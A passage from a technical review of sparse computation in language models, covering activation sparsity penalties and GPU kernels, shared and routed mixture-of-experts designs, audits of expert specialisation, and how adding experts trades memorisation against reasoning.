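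Skipping also can't begin until the gate has been through its own multiplication, because only $W_1 x$ reveals which units are at zero. Let the token's list have *D* numbers, the layer have *H* hidden units and a share *s* of them be at zero. Each matrix takes *HD* multiplications when it runs in full. With skipping, $W_1$ still takes *HD*, while $W_2$ and $W_3$ take only $(1-s)HD$ each. Lomeli and colleagues express the reduction as

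$$\frac{3HD}{HD + 2(1-s)HD} = \frac{3}{3-2s}$$

For *D* = 2,560 and *H* = 7,168, the full block takes 55 million multiplications. When 90% of the units are zero, it takes 22 million, 2.5 times fewer. The reduction is at most threefold, even if every unit is zero. In the older block with two matrices, it is at most twofold.

### What it takes to save time

One way past this limit is to predict the active units without running the first matrix. Li and colleagues pointed out that finding the units with the largest totals is a nearest-neighbour search, for which fast approximate methods exist. Systems such as PowerInfer, from 2023, use small predictors to identify the units a token is likely to activate. Lomeli and colleagues note that these predictors target ReLU models, whose activations already include zeros. The predictors must also be accurate, since missing an active unit changes the output.

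Lomeli and colleagues instead reduced the computation in the gate. They replaced $W_1$ with the product of two narrow matrices, plus a fixed matrix that has a single 1 in each row and takes almost no arithmetic to apply. The narrow matrices compress *x* to a vector an eighth as long, so the gate's share of the block's arithmetic falls from a third to about 7%. They used the saved parameters to enlarge the other two matrices. When 90% of the activations are zero, this block needs a sixth of the multiplications it would need if computed in full.

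Cetin and colleagues wrote new GPU routines to overcome the remaining obstacle, the hardware. The first routine divides the gate's output into groups of 256 units and, during the multiplication, packs each group's nonzero values together with their positions. A second routine reads the positions and loads only the matching parts of the other two matrices. It handles each token separately, so the tokens in a batch can use different units.

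That last property is valuable because software that shares one set of units across a batch must load every unit that any token uses. If each token leaves 90% of units at zero, independently of the other tokens, a batch of eight uses 57% of the units, and a batch of 64 uses nearly all of them. Lomeli and colleagues therefore recommend their method mainly for generating text one token at a time.

| Model | Zeros | What the researchers timed | Gain |
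|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with 11 billion parameters (Li and colleagues) | All but the 128 largest activations or fewer | Writing text, on one TPU (Google's AI chip) | About 10% less time |
| 0.5 to 2 billion parameters (Cetin and colleagues) | Over 99% | Whole model, on GPUs | 17% to 20.5% more tokens per second |
| 5.8 billion parameters, standard gate (Lomeli and colleagues) | 90% | Whole model, on a CPU | 1.53 times as fast |
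| The same model | 90% | Feed-forward blocks only, on a GPU | 2.06 times as fast |
| 5.8 billion parameters, cheap gate (Lomeli and colleagues) | 90% | Whole model, on a CPU | 1.88 times as fast |
| The same model | 90% | Feed-forward blocks only, on a GPU | 3.31 times as fast |

Sparse activations speed up a model by much less than they reduce its arithmetic. Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model skips roughly 40% of its arithmetic, which would make it more than one and a half times as fast if running time were proportional to FLOP count. In practice it ran about 1.18 times as fast, partly because the GPU does the remaining sparse work less efficiently than it did the full multiplications.

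### A price on each active unit

Cetin and colleagues got from 84% to over 99% zeros by adding a term to the training objective:

$$\text{prediction error} + \frac{\lambda}{LMN} \sum_{l,\,m,\,n} \bigl| h^{l}_{mn} \bigr|$$

Here $h^{l}_{mn}$ is the value of hidden unit *n* in layer *l* on token *m* after gating, *L* is the number of layers, *N* is the number of hidden units per layer, *M* is the number of tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is an L1 penalty, which sums absolute values. It pushes large and small values toward zero with equal strength, so it can make them exactly zero. A penalty on squares pushes less as a value shrinks, so it tends to leave many small nonzero values that the hardware would still have to multiply.

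The term comes closer to the compute price λ*C* than anything in the mixture-of-experts models. Suppose the software skips zeros. In Cetin and colleagues' model the list has 2,048 numbers, and each active unit needs one row or column from each of two matrices. That comes to 4 × 2,048 = 8,192 FLOPs. The compute on a token is then

$$C = C_0 + 8{,}192\, n$$

where *n* is the number of active units in all layers and $C_0$ covers everything that always runs. A true price would penalise *n*. But *n* changes in whole steps and has no gradient, so the penalty uses the size of the activations in its place. It reaches every active unit on every token, and the gradient carries it to the parameters that switched the unit on. A balancing loss loses its effect when usage reaches the target, whereas this penalty keeps pushing at any level of use. If one token becomes easier, the network can use fewer units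 on it, and no controller hands the saving to another token.

The penalty doesn't track FLOPs exactly. A unit with a value of 0.01 uses as many FLOPs as one with a value of 10 but incurs a thousandth of the penalty. Halving the entries of $W_3$ and doubling those of $W_2$ also halves the penalty without saving any FLOPs, since the output and the set of active units stay the same. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, limits this because it penalizes the doubled entries of $W_2$ more heavily.

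The penalty also ignores the number of sequential steps. It is the same for a computation that uses ten units in each of 20 layers as for one that uses 200 units of the same size in a single layer. The FLOP count is the same too, because all the layers run in both cases. If general-purpose reasoning consists of many sequential steps that each use few units, the penalty wouldn't discourage it much. It would more strongly discourage computations that need many units at once.

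Lomeli and colleagues used the same kind of penalty but let λ vary. They start with an ordinary trained model, replace SiLU with a function that is zero for negative inputs and identical to SiLU for positive ones, and continue training with the penalty. After every step *i*, they adjust its strength:

$$\lambda_{i+1} = \lambda_i \times 1.03^{\operatorname{sign}(s^\star - s_i)}$$

where $s_i$ is the current share of zeros and $s^\star$ the target, usually 90%. The exponent is 1 below the target and −1 above it, so 24 steps in a row on the same side double λ or halve it. This turns the price back into a budget. If the network learns to do the same work with fewer units, λ falls until use returns to the target, much as LongCat-Flash's controller fills the places that easy tokens give up. The difference is that λ is part of the training objective here, so each token's gradient does include the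 current price.

### What the penalty costs in quality

The loss from a moderate penalty is small. Cetin and colleagues compared three versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 30 billion tokens.

| Version | Active units per layer, out of 5,632 | Prediction error | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
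| ReLU with penalty | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |

The penalty removed 97% of the units that ReLU had left active and raised the prediction error by about 2%. Models with 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters lost at most 0.3 points on the tests. However, a penalty 1.5 times as strong reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 44.8%. Over 30% of the units also became permanently inactive at the recommended strength. Resetting some of their parameters during training raised the score to 46.6%, which suggests that part of the drop came from these inactive units rather than from the penalty itself.

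These tests are a weak check on reasoning because they are multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and school science, which a model answers without working through many steps. A penalty that damaged long computations could leave most of the scores intact.

Lomeli and colleagues report similar losses in performance when they convert finished models. In a model with 0.81 billion parameters, changing the activation function made 69% of activations zero and raised the prediction error by 0.36%. Adding the penalty made 89% of them zero and raised the error by 0.68%. Accuracy across a dozen short tasks fell by 0.4 points. It fell by 1.6 points with Qwen3-1.7B, which another team had trained.

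The penalty was also tested in a mixture-of-experts model that runs two of its eight experts on each token. A version that kept SiLU and had the same amount of further training without the penalty had an error of 1.981. With the penalty, 88.6% of the units inside the experts were zero, the experts needed about 2.4 times fewer multiplications, and the error was 2.064. Running only one expert per token halved the work and gave an error of 2.073. In this comparison, skipping single units saved more compute than skipping a whole expert and raised the error slightly less.

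A cap on active units can also change what a network learns. Li and colleagues trained vision transformers that keep only the 128 largest activations in each layer, much like top-k routing. With correct labels, the capped network matched the ordinary one at 74.8% accuracy. When 80% of the training labels were random, the capped network scored 30.8% on clean test images and the ordinary one 25.4%. The ordinary network's test accuracy began to fall after 45,000 steps while its training accuracy kept rising, a sign that it was memorising the wrong labels. The capped network kept improving. This is evidence against the idea that limiting compute favours lookup tables, at least when the limit is on active units, since memorising an arbitrary label may take many of them.

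### Which tokens use the most units

Cetin and colleagues counted active units for common tokens in the penalised model. Fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "nih" used the fewest, along with "doesn" and "couldn", after which the next token is easy to predict. "Formaldehyde", "Vermont" and "Greeks" were among those that used the most. This resembles how some routers give rare tokens more experts. The first tokens of a text used many more units than later ones. Under the strongest penalty, tokens activated fewer than one unit on average, but a small fraction still activated several hundred.

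The number of active units therefore varies a great deal between tokens, but the total compute hardly does. At 29 active units, the token-dependent part of a layer takes about 0.24 million FLOPs. The gate matrix takes 23 million for every token, and attention takes more than that. A token with ten times the average number of active units would use only about 4% more arithmetic in that layer. Without the penalty, 911 active units take 7.5 million FLOPs, so compute can vary more between tokens. A strong penalty reduces the average token's compute, and most of the feedforward compute that remains is the fixed amount needed to determine which units are active.

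### Harder inputs and a sparser last hidden state

A result from 2026 seems to point the other way. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, report that harder inputs make a model's internal state sparser. They measured the last hidden state, which is the list of numbers for the prompt's final token after the last layer. The model uses this list to predict the next token. Their main measure, top-k energy, is the share of the list's total squared size that sits in its largest entries:

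$$S(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}_k} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

where *h* is the list, *d* its length and $\mathcal{T}_k$ the set of the largest *k* per cent of entries, ignoring signs. Take a list with one entry of 3 and nine entries of 1. The largest 10% is a single entry, and it holds 9 of the total of 18, so the energy is 50%. If the nine small entries were 0.1 instead, the energy would be 99%. Both lists have ten nonzero entries, and multiplying either by the next matrix takes the same number of operations. "Sparse" here means concentrated in a few large numbers.

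Jin, Yin and colleagues made inputs harder in four ways and tested them mainly on Qwen2.5 models, which answered without writing out any reasoning. Energy rose with the difficulty level of the competition problems in MATH-500, and with difficulty scores in a sample of 10,000 other maths problems. It also rose when multiple-choice questions had 15 or 20 options instead of ten, when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, and when the context grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The trend appears in averages but is noisy for single inputs, and it is much stronger in the last layer than in the middle of the network.

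To look for the cause, Jin, Yin and colleagues trained models from scratch on invented facts that followed logical rules. In the largest, with 1.34 billion parameters, the top 5% of entries held 29.6% of the energy on facts from its training data and 30.1% on unfamiliar combinations of rules. Smaller models showed no clear trend. During training, the top 5%'s share first rose to about 32% and then fell to about 28%, while accuracy stayed high. They conclude that a model gradually spreads familiar inputs over more entries, and that unfamiliar ones stay concentrated because this process is incomplete for them. The toy model supports this explanation only weakly, because its differences are at most about 0.6 of a percentage point.

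The measure describes the state the layers produce, not how many hidden units they used to produce it, so it can't show that a network falls back on rules that need less computation when an input is hard or unfamiliar. These models also have SiLU gates, so standard software runs every unit on every input. Two prompts of equal length therefore take the same number of FLOPs, regardless of their energy.

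With longer contexts, compute rose along with the energy. To process one token, a layer whose hidden states have 1,000 entries uses an estimated 24 million FLOPs plus 4,000 for each token in the context. The final token therefore takes 56 million FLOPs after 8,000 tokens and 280 million after 64,000, five times as much, even though the longer context gave a sparser last hidden state.

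## Shared always-active experts and routed specialists

A sparse network still runs its gate matrices and attention on every token, however few of its units are active. Some mixture-of-experts models deliberately add to this fixed computation by running one or more "shared" experts on every token, whatever the router's scores. The router chooses which of the other experts to run. The shared experts are meant to hold what all text needs, leaving the routed experts free to specialise.

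### Small routed experts beside a shared one

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *DeepSeekMoE* that when a layer has only 8 or 16 large experts, as in some earlier models, each expert has to store unrelated kinds of knowledge. Several experts also separately learn the same common knowledge, such as basic grammar, because tokens need it wherever the router sends them.

Their starting point was GShard, a Google design, with 16 experts per layer and two running on each token. They cut each expert into four, which gave 64 small experts, and ran eight. The arithmetic per token stayed the same, but the number of possible combinations rose from 120 to 4.4 billion. Then they made one of the 64 a shared expert and let the router choose seven of the other 63. With $K_s$ shared experts, the layer's output is

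$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{K_s} E^{\text{shared}}_j(x) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i \, E_i(x)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of routed experts that run. The shared expert's output has no router weight, so it always enters at full strength. Rajbhandari and colleagues had already used always-active experts in 2022, but for engineering reasons.

Dai and colleagues trained both designs on 100 billion tokens, with 2 billion parameters in total and 0.3 billion active. On the Pile, a large collection of text, GShard's prediction error was 1.867 and the new model's was 1.808. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to reach the same error. Both changes seem to have helped. Turning one of GShard's 16 large experts into a shared one raised most test scores, and splitting the experts more finely raised them further. The number of shared experts made little difference. With 64 small experts, sharing one,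 two or four of them gave errors of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811.

To test the shared expert's role, Dai and colleagues switched it off in the trained model and ran eight routed experts instead of seven. The error rose from 1.808 to 2.414, worse than the 2.060 of a dense model with a tenth of the parameters. They concluded that routed experts can't replace the shared one. That is true of this network, whose routed experts were always trained with the shared expert's output, but it doesn't show that a network trained without a shared expert would be worse.

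DeepSeek has kept shared experts, with two per layer in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and one in DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba's Qwen3 models of 2025 dropped them, and Li writes that these models rely on balancing over the whole batch to let commonly used abilities form among the routed experts. OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b don't have shared experts either. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, from 2026, runs a dense block in parallel with its routed experts. Li lists a shared path as an optional part of the usual 2026 recipe. One hardware reason to keep it is that chips can compute the shared part while they wait for routed tokens to travel between them.

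### What an always-active expert costs

The cost of a computation depends on where the network stores it. Take again a layer with 64 experts, four of which run on each token, at 16 million FLOPs per expert. Suppose that some computation fills a whole expert and that a share *q* of all tokens needs it. In a shared expert, it costs *c* = 16 million FLOPs on every token. In the routed part, balancing holds each expert to about 6.25% of tokens, so a more widely needed computation must exist in several copies. With *N* routed experts and *k* places,

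$$\text{copies} = \max\!\left(1, \frac{qN}{k}\right), \qquad \text{average cost per token} = c \cdot \max\!\left(q, \frac{k}{N}\right)$$

| Tokens that need the computation | Average FLOPs per token if shared | Average FLOPs per token if routed | Copies if routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 million | 16 million | 16 |
| 25% | 16 million | 4 million | 4 |
| 1% | 16 million | 1 million | 1 |

A shared expert therefore saves parameters when many tokens need its computation, but wastes arithmetic when few do. Routing can waste arithmetic too. In the last row, only 160,000 of the 1 million FLOPs go to tokens that need the computation, because load balancing also sends other tokens to the expert.

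The layer still has a fixed compute budget, so these figures don't act as a penalty during training. A shared expert takes one place away from the router, so the layer loses whatever the next-best routed expert would have contributed.

As part of a study of more than 2,000 training runs with models of up to 6.6 billion parameters, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, measured the effect of replacing some routed experts with an always-active one, which they call a generalist. The generalist had an eighth, a quarter or half the hidden units of an ordinary feed-forward block, and they ran fewer routed experts to keep the number of active parameters equal. With quarter-size experts, a quarter-size generalist and three routed experts took the place of four routed experts. In every configuration, the model with the generalist predicted held-out text about as well as the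 model without it, or slightly worse. Their introduction makes the stronger claim that generalists "consistently hurt".

Li, Rothermel and colleagues note that OLMoE's developers also found that shared experts made predictions worse, while *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) calls them essential. They suspect that the paper's conclusions apply only to the range of models it covers.

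Their result also seems to conflict with Dai and colleagues' ablation. *Slicing and Dicing* used about 20 training tokens per active parameter, while *DeepSeekMoE* used more than 300. Dai and colleagues also compared one shared expert with none only for the large experts, where duplication may be worse. Either difference could explain the disagreement. On the current evidence, a shared expert improves prediction only slightly, if at all, once a layer has many small experts.

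Shared experts are also a minor part of what runs on every token. DeepSeekMoE 16B, the larger model from Dai and colleagues, has 16.4 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion per token, with two shared experts and six of 64 routed experts active in most layers. The 58 idle experts account for the 13.6 billion difference, so one expert has about 0.23 billion parameters across all layers. The six routed experts use 1.4 billion, the two shared ones 0.5 billion, and attention and the remaining parts about 0.9 billion. The parts that run on every token thus make up half of the active parameters but only 8% of the model. A computation that every token needs could therefore be done outside the shared experts, for example in attention.

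### The Standing Committee

It could also settle in routed experts that the router picks again and again. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for such experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, among them mathematics, chemistry, the humanities, and business and law. For each expert *i* in layer ℓ and each domain τ, they computed an Expert Contribution Index:

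$$c_{i,\tau}^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_\tau}\left[ G^{(\ell)}(x)_i \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_\tau$ is the set of questions in the domain, and $G^{(\ell)}(x)_i$ is the weight that the router's softmax gives expert $i$ on question $x$, normally read at the question's last token. An expert with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on three physics questions has an index of 0.2 for physics.

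They then ranked the experts within each domain and kept those that reached the top *k* in more than 80% of domains, or at least eight of the nine. From these they selected every expert that no other candidate beat on both average rank and consistency of rank. They call these experts the layer's Standing Committee. The last two columns of the table are sums of their per-layer figures.

| Model | Routed experts run | Shared experts | Committee members per layer | Committee's share of routing weight | Average over layers | Layers where it takes over half |
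|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 14.5% to 44.0% | 26% | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0 | 1 to 5 | 14.2% to 67.0% | 36% | 5 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 2 | 1 to 4 | 20.4% to 70.5% | 43% | 10 of 26 |

In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a committee of four experts gets 70.5% of the routing weight and the other 60 share the rest, so the average member gets about 36 times as much as the average non-member. Wang, Xu and colleagues write that the committee consistently takes most of the routing weight, but their tables show this in only 15 of 90 layers. One appendix table lists index values of 0.78 to 0.88 for four experts in the same layer. Under the index's formula, a layer's values can't add up to more than 1, so that table must use some other scale.

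Reading the router at the last token is a more serious limitation. Load balancing should stop any expert from running on every token, since an even load in DeepSeek-V2-Lite gives each expert 9.4% of them. But an expert can still run at the end of nearly every question and take an ordinary share of tokens elsewhere. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words, such as "Answer:". If these prompts did, the router would receive much the same input at the last token whether the question was about chemistry or law. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) explains why similar inputs lead to similar routing, since the router must give similar scores to tokens with similar hidden states.

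Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, which don't share a format. Committees again had one to four members, with 12% to 66% of the weight. Of the 28 committee members they list for the web texts across 14 layers, eight were also on the same layer's MMLU committee, compared with about one expected by chance. So some experts recur across very different text, but most of the committee depends on what the model is reading.

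Wang, Xu and colleagues also looked at which words go to committee members. In OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "Which", "What" and "Suppose" went to the same few members in several domains, as did "the", "a" and "in". Chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many experts. They conclude that the committee controls reasoning and syntax, while the other experts supply knowledge. The evidence is reasonable for syntax but weak for reasoning, because "What" is a common word at the start of a question and handling it doesn't require inference. The method also favours common words, because it marks a link only when a word activates an expert in at least three domains, and few chemical symbols occur in that many.

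In a further test, Wang, Xu and colleagues removed the committee from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaled the remaining weights. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% when they removed layer 2's committee, 9% for layer 10 and 3% for layer 26. The share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. Layer 10's committee is a single expert, so the model can depend heavily on one of that layer's 64 routed experts. But they acknowledge that they didn't mask random experts, or equally active ones from outside the committee, for comparison. Removing any expert with a quarter of the layer's weight might do similar damage.

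They suggest as well that load balancing works against a natural tendency to centralise. They trained no models, so they couldn't test this.

### Domain experts and driver experts

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished how selective an expert is for one kind of text from how much the output depends on that expert. The committee audit combines these two properties. They examined Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE 16B and Qwen1.5-MoE on MMLU, grade-school maths problems, and dialogue from the television series *Friends* that people had labelled by emotion.

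A *domain expert* is one that the router prefers for a particular domain. Hu and colleagues score expert *i* on domain *D* as

$$S_i(D) = \bigl(1 - H_i(D)\bigr)\, A_i(D)$$

where $A_i$ is the share of inputs on which the expert runs and $H_i$ is the average of $-p \log p$, with *p* the expert's weight among those that run. They intend the first factor to measure the router's certainty. With natural logarithms, however, $-p \log p$ never exceeds 0.37, so that factor always lies between 0.63 and 1, and the score mostly tracks how often the expert runs. Their discussion of the results is confusing too, because it treats unusually low scores as signs of specialisation, although the definition says high ones.

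A *driver expert* is one whose routing score strongly affects the answer. To find driver experts, Hu and colleagues changed an expert's score by one unit and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities shifted. This effect was largest in the middle layers.

General experts, which had no marked preference for a domain, accounted for most activations on all three kinds of text. The words linked with the other two types, domain experts and driver experts, partly match the committee audit. On MMLU, "revolution" and "treaty" were linked with domain experts, and "what", "how" and "because" with driver experts. On maths the two types overlap, with "sum" and "average" appearing in both lists.

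Hu and colleagues also weakened chosen experts by multiplying their scores by a number below 1, such as 0.8. On maths, this cut accuracy by 5 to 9 points for driver experts and 1 to 3 points for domain experts. On MMLU, weakening the driver experts cut accuracy by a point or less. Strengthening either type helped slightly, but the maths scores for the two types were identical to four digits on all three models, so either the two sets contain nearly the same experts or the table has an error. The tables also include no comparison with random experts, so they show that the chosen experts matter on maths but not whether they matter more than others.

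### Experts that cover unrelated topics

Both audits sort experts into generalists and specialists. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that most experts in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b fit neither description. One expert, for example, handled both spices and instructions to the C compiler. The study used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal state into features that people can often name, such as "spices and herbs". For each expert, it took the 20 features that best predicted when the expert would run and sorted them into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject would have all its features in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b.

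Lasy and colleagues give two explanations. Unrelated topics rarely appear together, so they can share an expert's parameters with little interference. Balancing may also spread the tokens of a single text over many experts if training batches contain few kinds of text. Their account fits earlier findings that seem to show specialists. For example, Fayyaz and colleagues showed that disabling a small set of experts can switch a model's refusals of unsafe requests on or off. Those experts therefore take part in refusals, but they may also do much else.

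However, *RouterInterp* can't rule out a Standing Committee. The method assigns each feature to at most one expert to highlight how experts differ, so it is poorly suited to finding features that many experts share. It also hasn't been tested on models with shared experts.

Smaller experts may specialise more cleanly. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports clear specialisations in experts so small that each can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the token's state. Routing separated words by grammatical class, and when the same word appeared in different contexts, 86% of the experts it was routed through were different.

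These results qualify the idea that a model uses routed compute only where a token needs it. The router selects a whole expert, so when a token about spices goes to the mixed expert, the model also uses FLOPs on the parameters for the C compiler. Activation sparsity inside the expert could avoid some of that work, as in the mixture-of-experts model that Lomeli and colleagues trained with a penalty on active units.

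### Where general machinery settles

Shared experts use compute on every token and routed experts only on some, which suggests that general machinery should settle in the shared experts and narrow knowledge in the routed ones. Training has a reason to produce this division even without a penalty on compute. In DeepSeekMoE 16B, a shared expert receives a gradient from every token and a routed expert from about 9% of them, so patterns that occur everywhere dominate what the shared expert learns. A fact that few tokens need has to compete with those patterns for the shared expert's parameters, but it meets less competition in a routed expert. The pressure comes from limited parameters, since storing a narrow fact in a shared expert uses no extra compute.

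The evidence that shared experts do the general work is mixed. The large error after Dai and colleagues disabled the shared expert fits this claim. The Standing Committee fits it less well, because its members are routed experts. If shared experts absorbed the common work, the committee should be weakest in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only audited model that has them, but it takes the largest share of the weight there. That model also runs six routed experts instead of eight, which by itself raises each one's share, so three models can't settle the matter. The audits also measured only the routed experts, not attention or the shared experts, which may do much of the general work.

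There is better evidence that routed experts are narrow. Rare and technical words go to many different experts, and the features that predict an expert's use tend to be specific. But each specialist handles a mix of unrelated topics, so one that handles eleven narrow topics can look like a generalist in an audit that only counts how many domains use it.

An expert can also serve every domain and still do something narrow. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts in the late layers of OLMoE that perform small tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Such an expert processes tokens from physics, economics or any other subject that uses formulas, but it only applies a heuristic. General-purpose reasoning would need several steps, and a single expert performs only one. Both audits examine experts layer by layer, without following a computation from one layer to the next, so they can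 show that a part of the network is widely used but not that it reasons.

A better test would train matched models with and without shared experts and measure routing at every token, not only the last. Researchers would disable the shared expert, the most-used routed experts and equally weighted random ones in turn, and record the rise in error separately for function words, rare facts and the steps of multi-step problems. If the claim is right, disabling the shared expert should raise error on function words and reasoning steps in every subject, while disabling a routed expert should raise error on a few kinds of fact. If disabling the shared expert raises error only on function words, it holds common heuristics and the reasoning happens elsewhere in the model.

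## What extra experts buy: stored knowledge or reasoning

If routed experts mostly hold narrow knowledge, then adding experts while running the same number on each token should improve a model's recall of facts more than its reasoning. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tests this prediction on a family of models trained for the study.

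### The sweep

All the models follow Mixtral's design, and the main ones have 16 layers. Nakamura and colleagues varied the width (the length of each token's list of numbers) from 512 to 2,048, the experts per layer from 8 to 256, and *k* from 2 to 16. They tried fewer combinations at the largest width to save compute. Every model in the main sweep trained on the same 125 billion tokens: 43 billion from web text, 32 billion from mathematics, 49 billion from scientific and reference text, and 1 billion from code.

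They tested memory with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. They tested reasoning with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and GSM-Plus, a larger set of altered versions of those problems.

With width and *k* fixed, adding experts kept lowering the training loss and raising scores on the two memory tests. On the maths tests, the error on the correct answers fell at first and then rose. Past that point, models with more experts solved fewer problems, even though their training loss was lower.

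### More active compute at the same training loss

A model with many experts and a small *k* can reach the same training loss as one with fewer experts and a larger *k*. The two score about the same on memory tests, but the one that uses more active compute does better on maths tests. This advantage depends on the amount of active compute, not the number of experts that supply it. Nakamura and colleagues found that changing *k* made almost no difference when the number of active parameters stayed equal. For example, eight experts at width 1,024 have as many parameters as two at width 2,048.

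A larger *k* increases both the arithmetic per token and the training each expert gets, so the sweep can't separate their effects on reasoning. With 16 experts and a balanced load, each expert processes about 16 billion of the 125 billion tokens at *k* = 2 and about 63 billion at *k* = 8.

In a side experiment, Nakamura and colleagues took a model with 128 experts, trained at *k* = 2, and raised *k* only when it answered questions. Doubling *k* sometimes helped when the model answered once, but the original setting was best when it made many attempts at each problem. Extra compute seems to help only if that many experts have learned to work together.

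### Twenty tokens per parameter

The other main finding is that memory scores rose steadily as total parameters increased and the ratio of training tokens to parameters fell, while maths scores peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had found the same ratio best for dense models in 2022.

In these models an expert of width *d* has three matrices of *d* by 2*d* numbers, or $6d^2$ parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, 125 billion tokens suit a model of 6.25 billion parameters. Ignoring everything except the experts, that gives:

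| Width | Parameters in one expert | Experts per layer at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.6 million | about 250 |
| 1,024 | 6.3 million | about 60 |
| 2,048 | 25 million | about 16 |

This arithmetic probably explains another result from Nakamura and colleagues, who also compared models with equal active compute. Models with more experts did better on every test when active compute was low, but models with fewer experts did better at maths when it was high. The narrow models in the table can grow to almost the full 256 experts before they run short of data, while the widest run short after 16. A model of width 2,048 with 64 experts has about 26 billion parameters and fewer than five training tokens per parameter. Too little training data may therefore cause much of the harm that seems to come from sparsity. Active compute still mattered separately, because models with a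 larger *k* did better at maths at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

The ratio doesn't explain everything either. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model (width 2,048, 16 experts, *k* = 2) on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion, which raised the ratio from about 19 to about 150.

| Test | 125 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9% | 53.5% |
| HellaSwag | 42.6% | 53.8% |
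| GSM8K | 31.8% | 36.3% |
| GSM-Plus | 18.8% | 21.4% |

They describe reasoning as "data-hungry", yet here the extra data mostly improved memory. They attribute this to the added text coming mostly from the general web, which contains many facts and little mathematics. The best ratio for reasoning therefore depends on the kind of text the tokens come from.

The pattern extends beyond arithmetic. In models trained mainly on Python code, scores on two programming tests also began to fall once the wider models had too many experts. Factors other than sparsity can also make maths scores diverge from training loss. Among models with the same loss, lower learning rates and smaller starting parameters gave better maths scores.

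### Whether post-training changes the pattern

Developers usually train a model further after it has learned to predict text, which might remove the peak before anyone uses the model. Nakamura and colleagues tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers. They also tried sampling 128 solutions to each problem from the unchanged model and taking the most common answer. Both methods raised GSM8K scores, but neither removed the peak. Running GRPO on harder competition problems instead gave the same result.

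Post-training left the pattern in place on most of the tests, with one exception. The training text included GSM8K's own practice problems and billions of tokens of synthetic problems, many of them modelled on GSM8K. When Nakamura and colleagues removed these sources and trained again, the peak survived in single answers and in the vote over 128 answers, but the pattern changed somewhat after GRPO. They left the reason for later work. More attempts eased the decline for models with *k* = 8 and worsened it for those with *k* = 2.

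### A graph problem that needs width

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) had already argued that extra experts help memory more than reasoning, and they offered a proof for one kind of problem. The model is given a list of a graph's edges and must decide whether a path of exactly two edges leads from a given source to a given destination. Such a path exists if some vertex (point) is a neighbour of both, so the model has to compare two lists of neighbours.

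In a transformer with one layer, the final token learns about the edges only through attention, which hands it a list of *m* numbers, where *m* is the width. Each number carries about $\log N$ bits if the input has *N* tokens. Comparing two arbitrary sets of neighbours among |*V*| vertices takes about |*V*| bits of communication, so

$$m \log N \gtrsim |V|, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \gtrsim \frac{|V|}{\log N}$$

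The experts run after this bottleneck and can't recover information that never got through it.

A dense model's parameter count grows with $m^2$, and that of a model with *K* experts grows with $K m^2$, so an expert model of equal size must be narrower by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. Jelassi and colleagues show that a dense model of width |*V*| can solve the problem. With 1,000 vertices and an input of about a million tokens, $\log N$ is 20 and the bound, ignoring constants, requires a width of 50. An expert model the same size as that dense model is narrower than 50 if it has more than 400 experts, so it cannot solve the problem.

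The proof is about width and places no restriction on what happens after attention. Running all 400 experts at once therefore wouldn't help, and an enormous dense block behind the same narrow attention would also fail. The proof shows that spending a fixed parameter budget on experts leaves a narrower model, but not that routing itself makes a model worse at reasoning.

In theory, experts reduce the number of active parameters a model needs for memorization. Suppose a model must store arbitrary yes-or-no labels for *n* inputs. A dense model needs about *n* parameters and uses all of them on every input. An expert model of width *m* needs about as many in total, but with $\sqrt{n/m}$ experts it can use roughly $\sqrt{nm}$ per input. For a million inputs and a width of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 100 experts and about 10,000 active parameters, compared with a million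 for the dense model.

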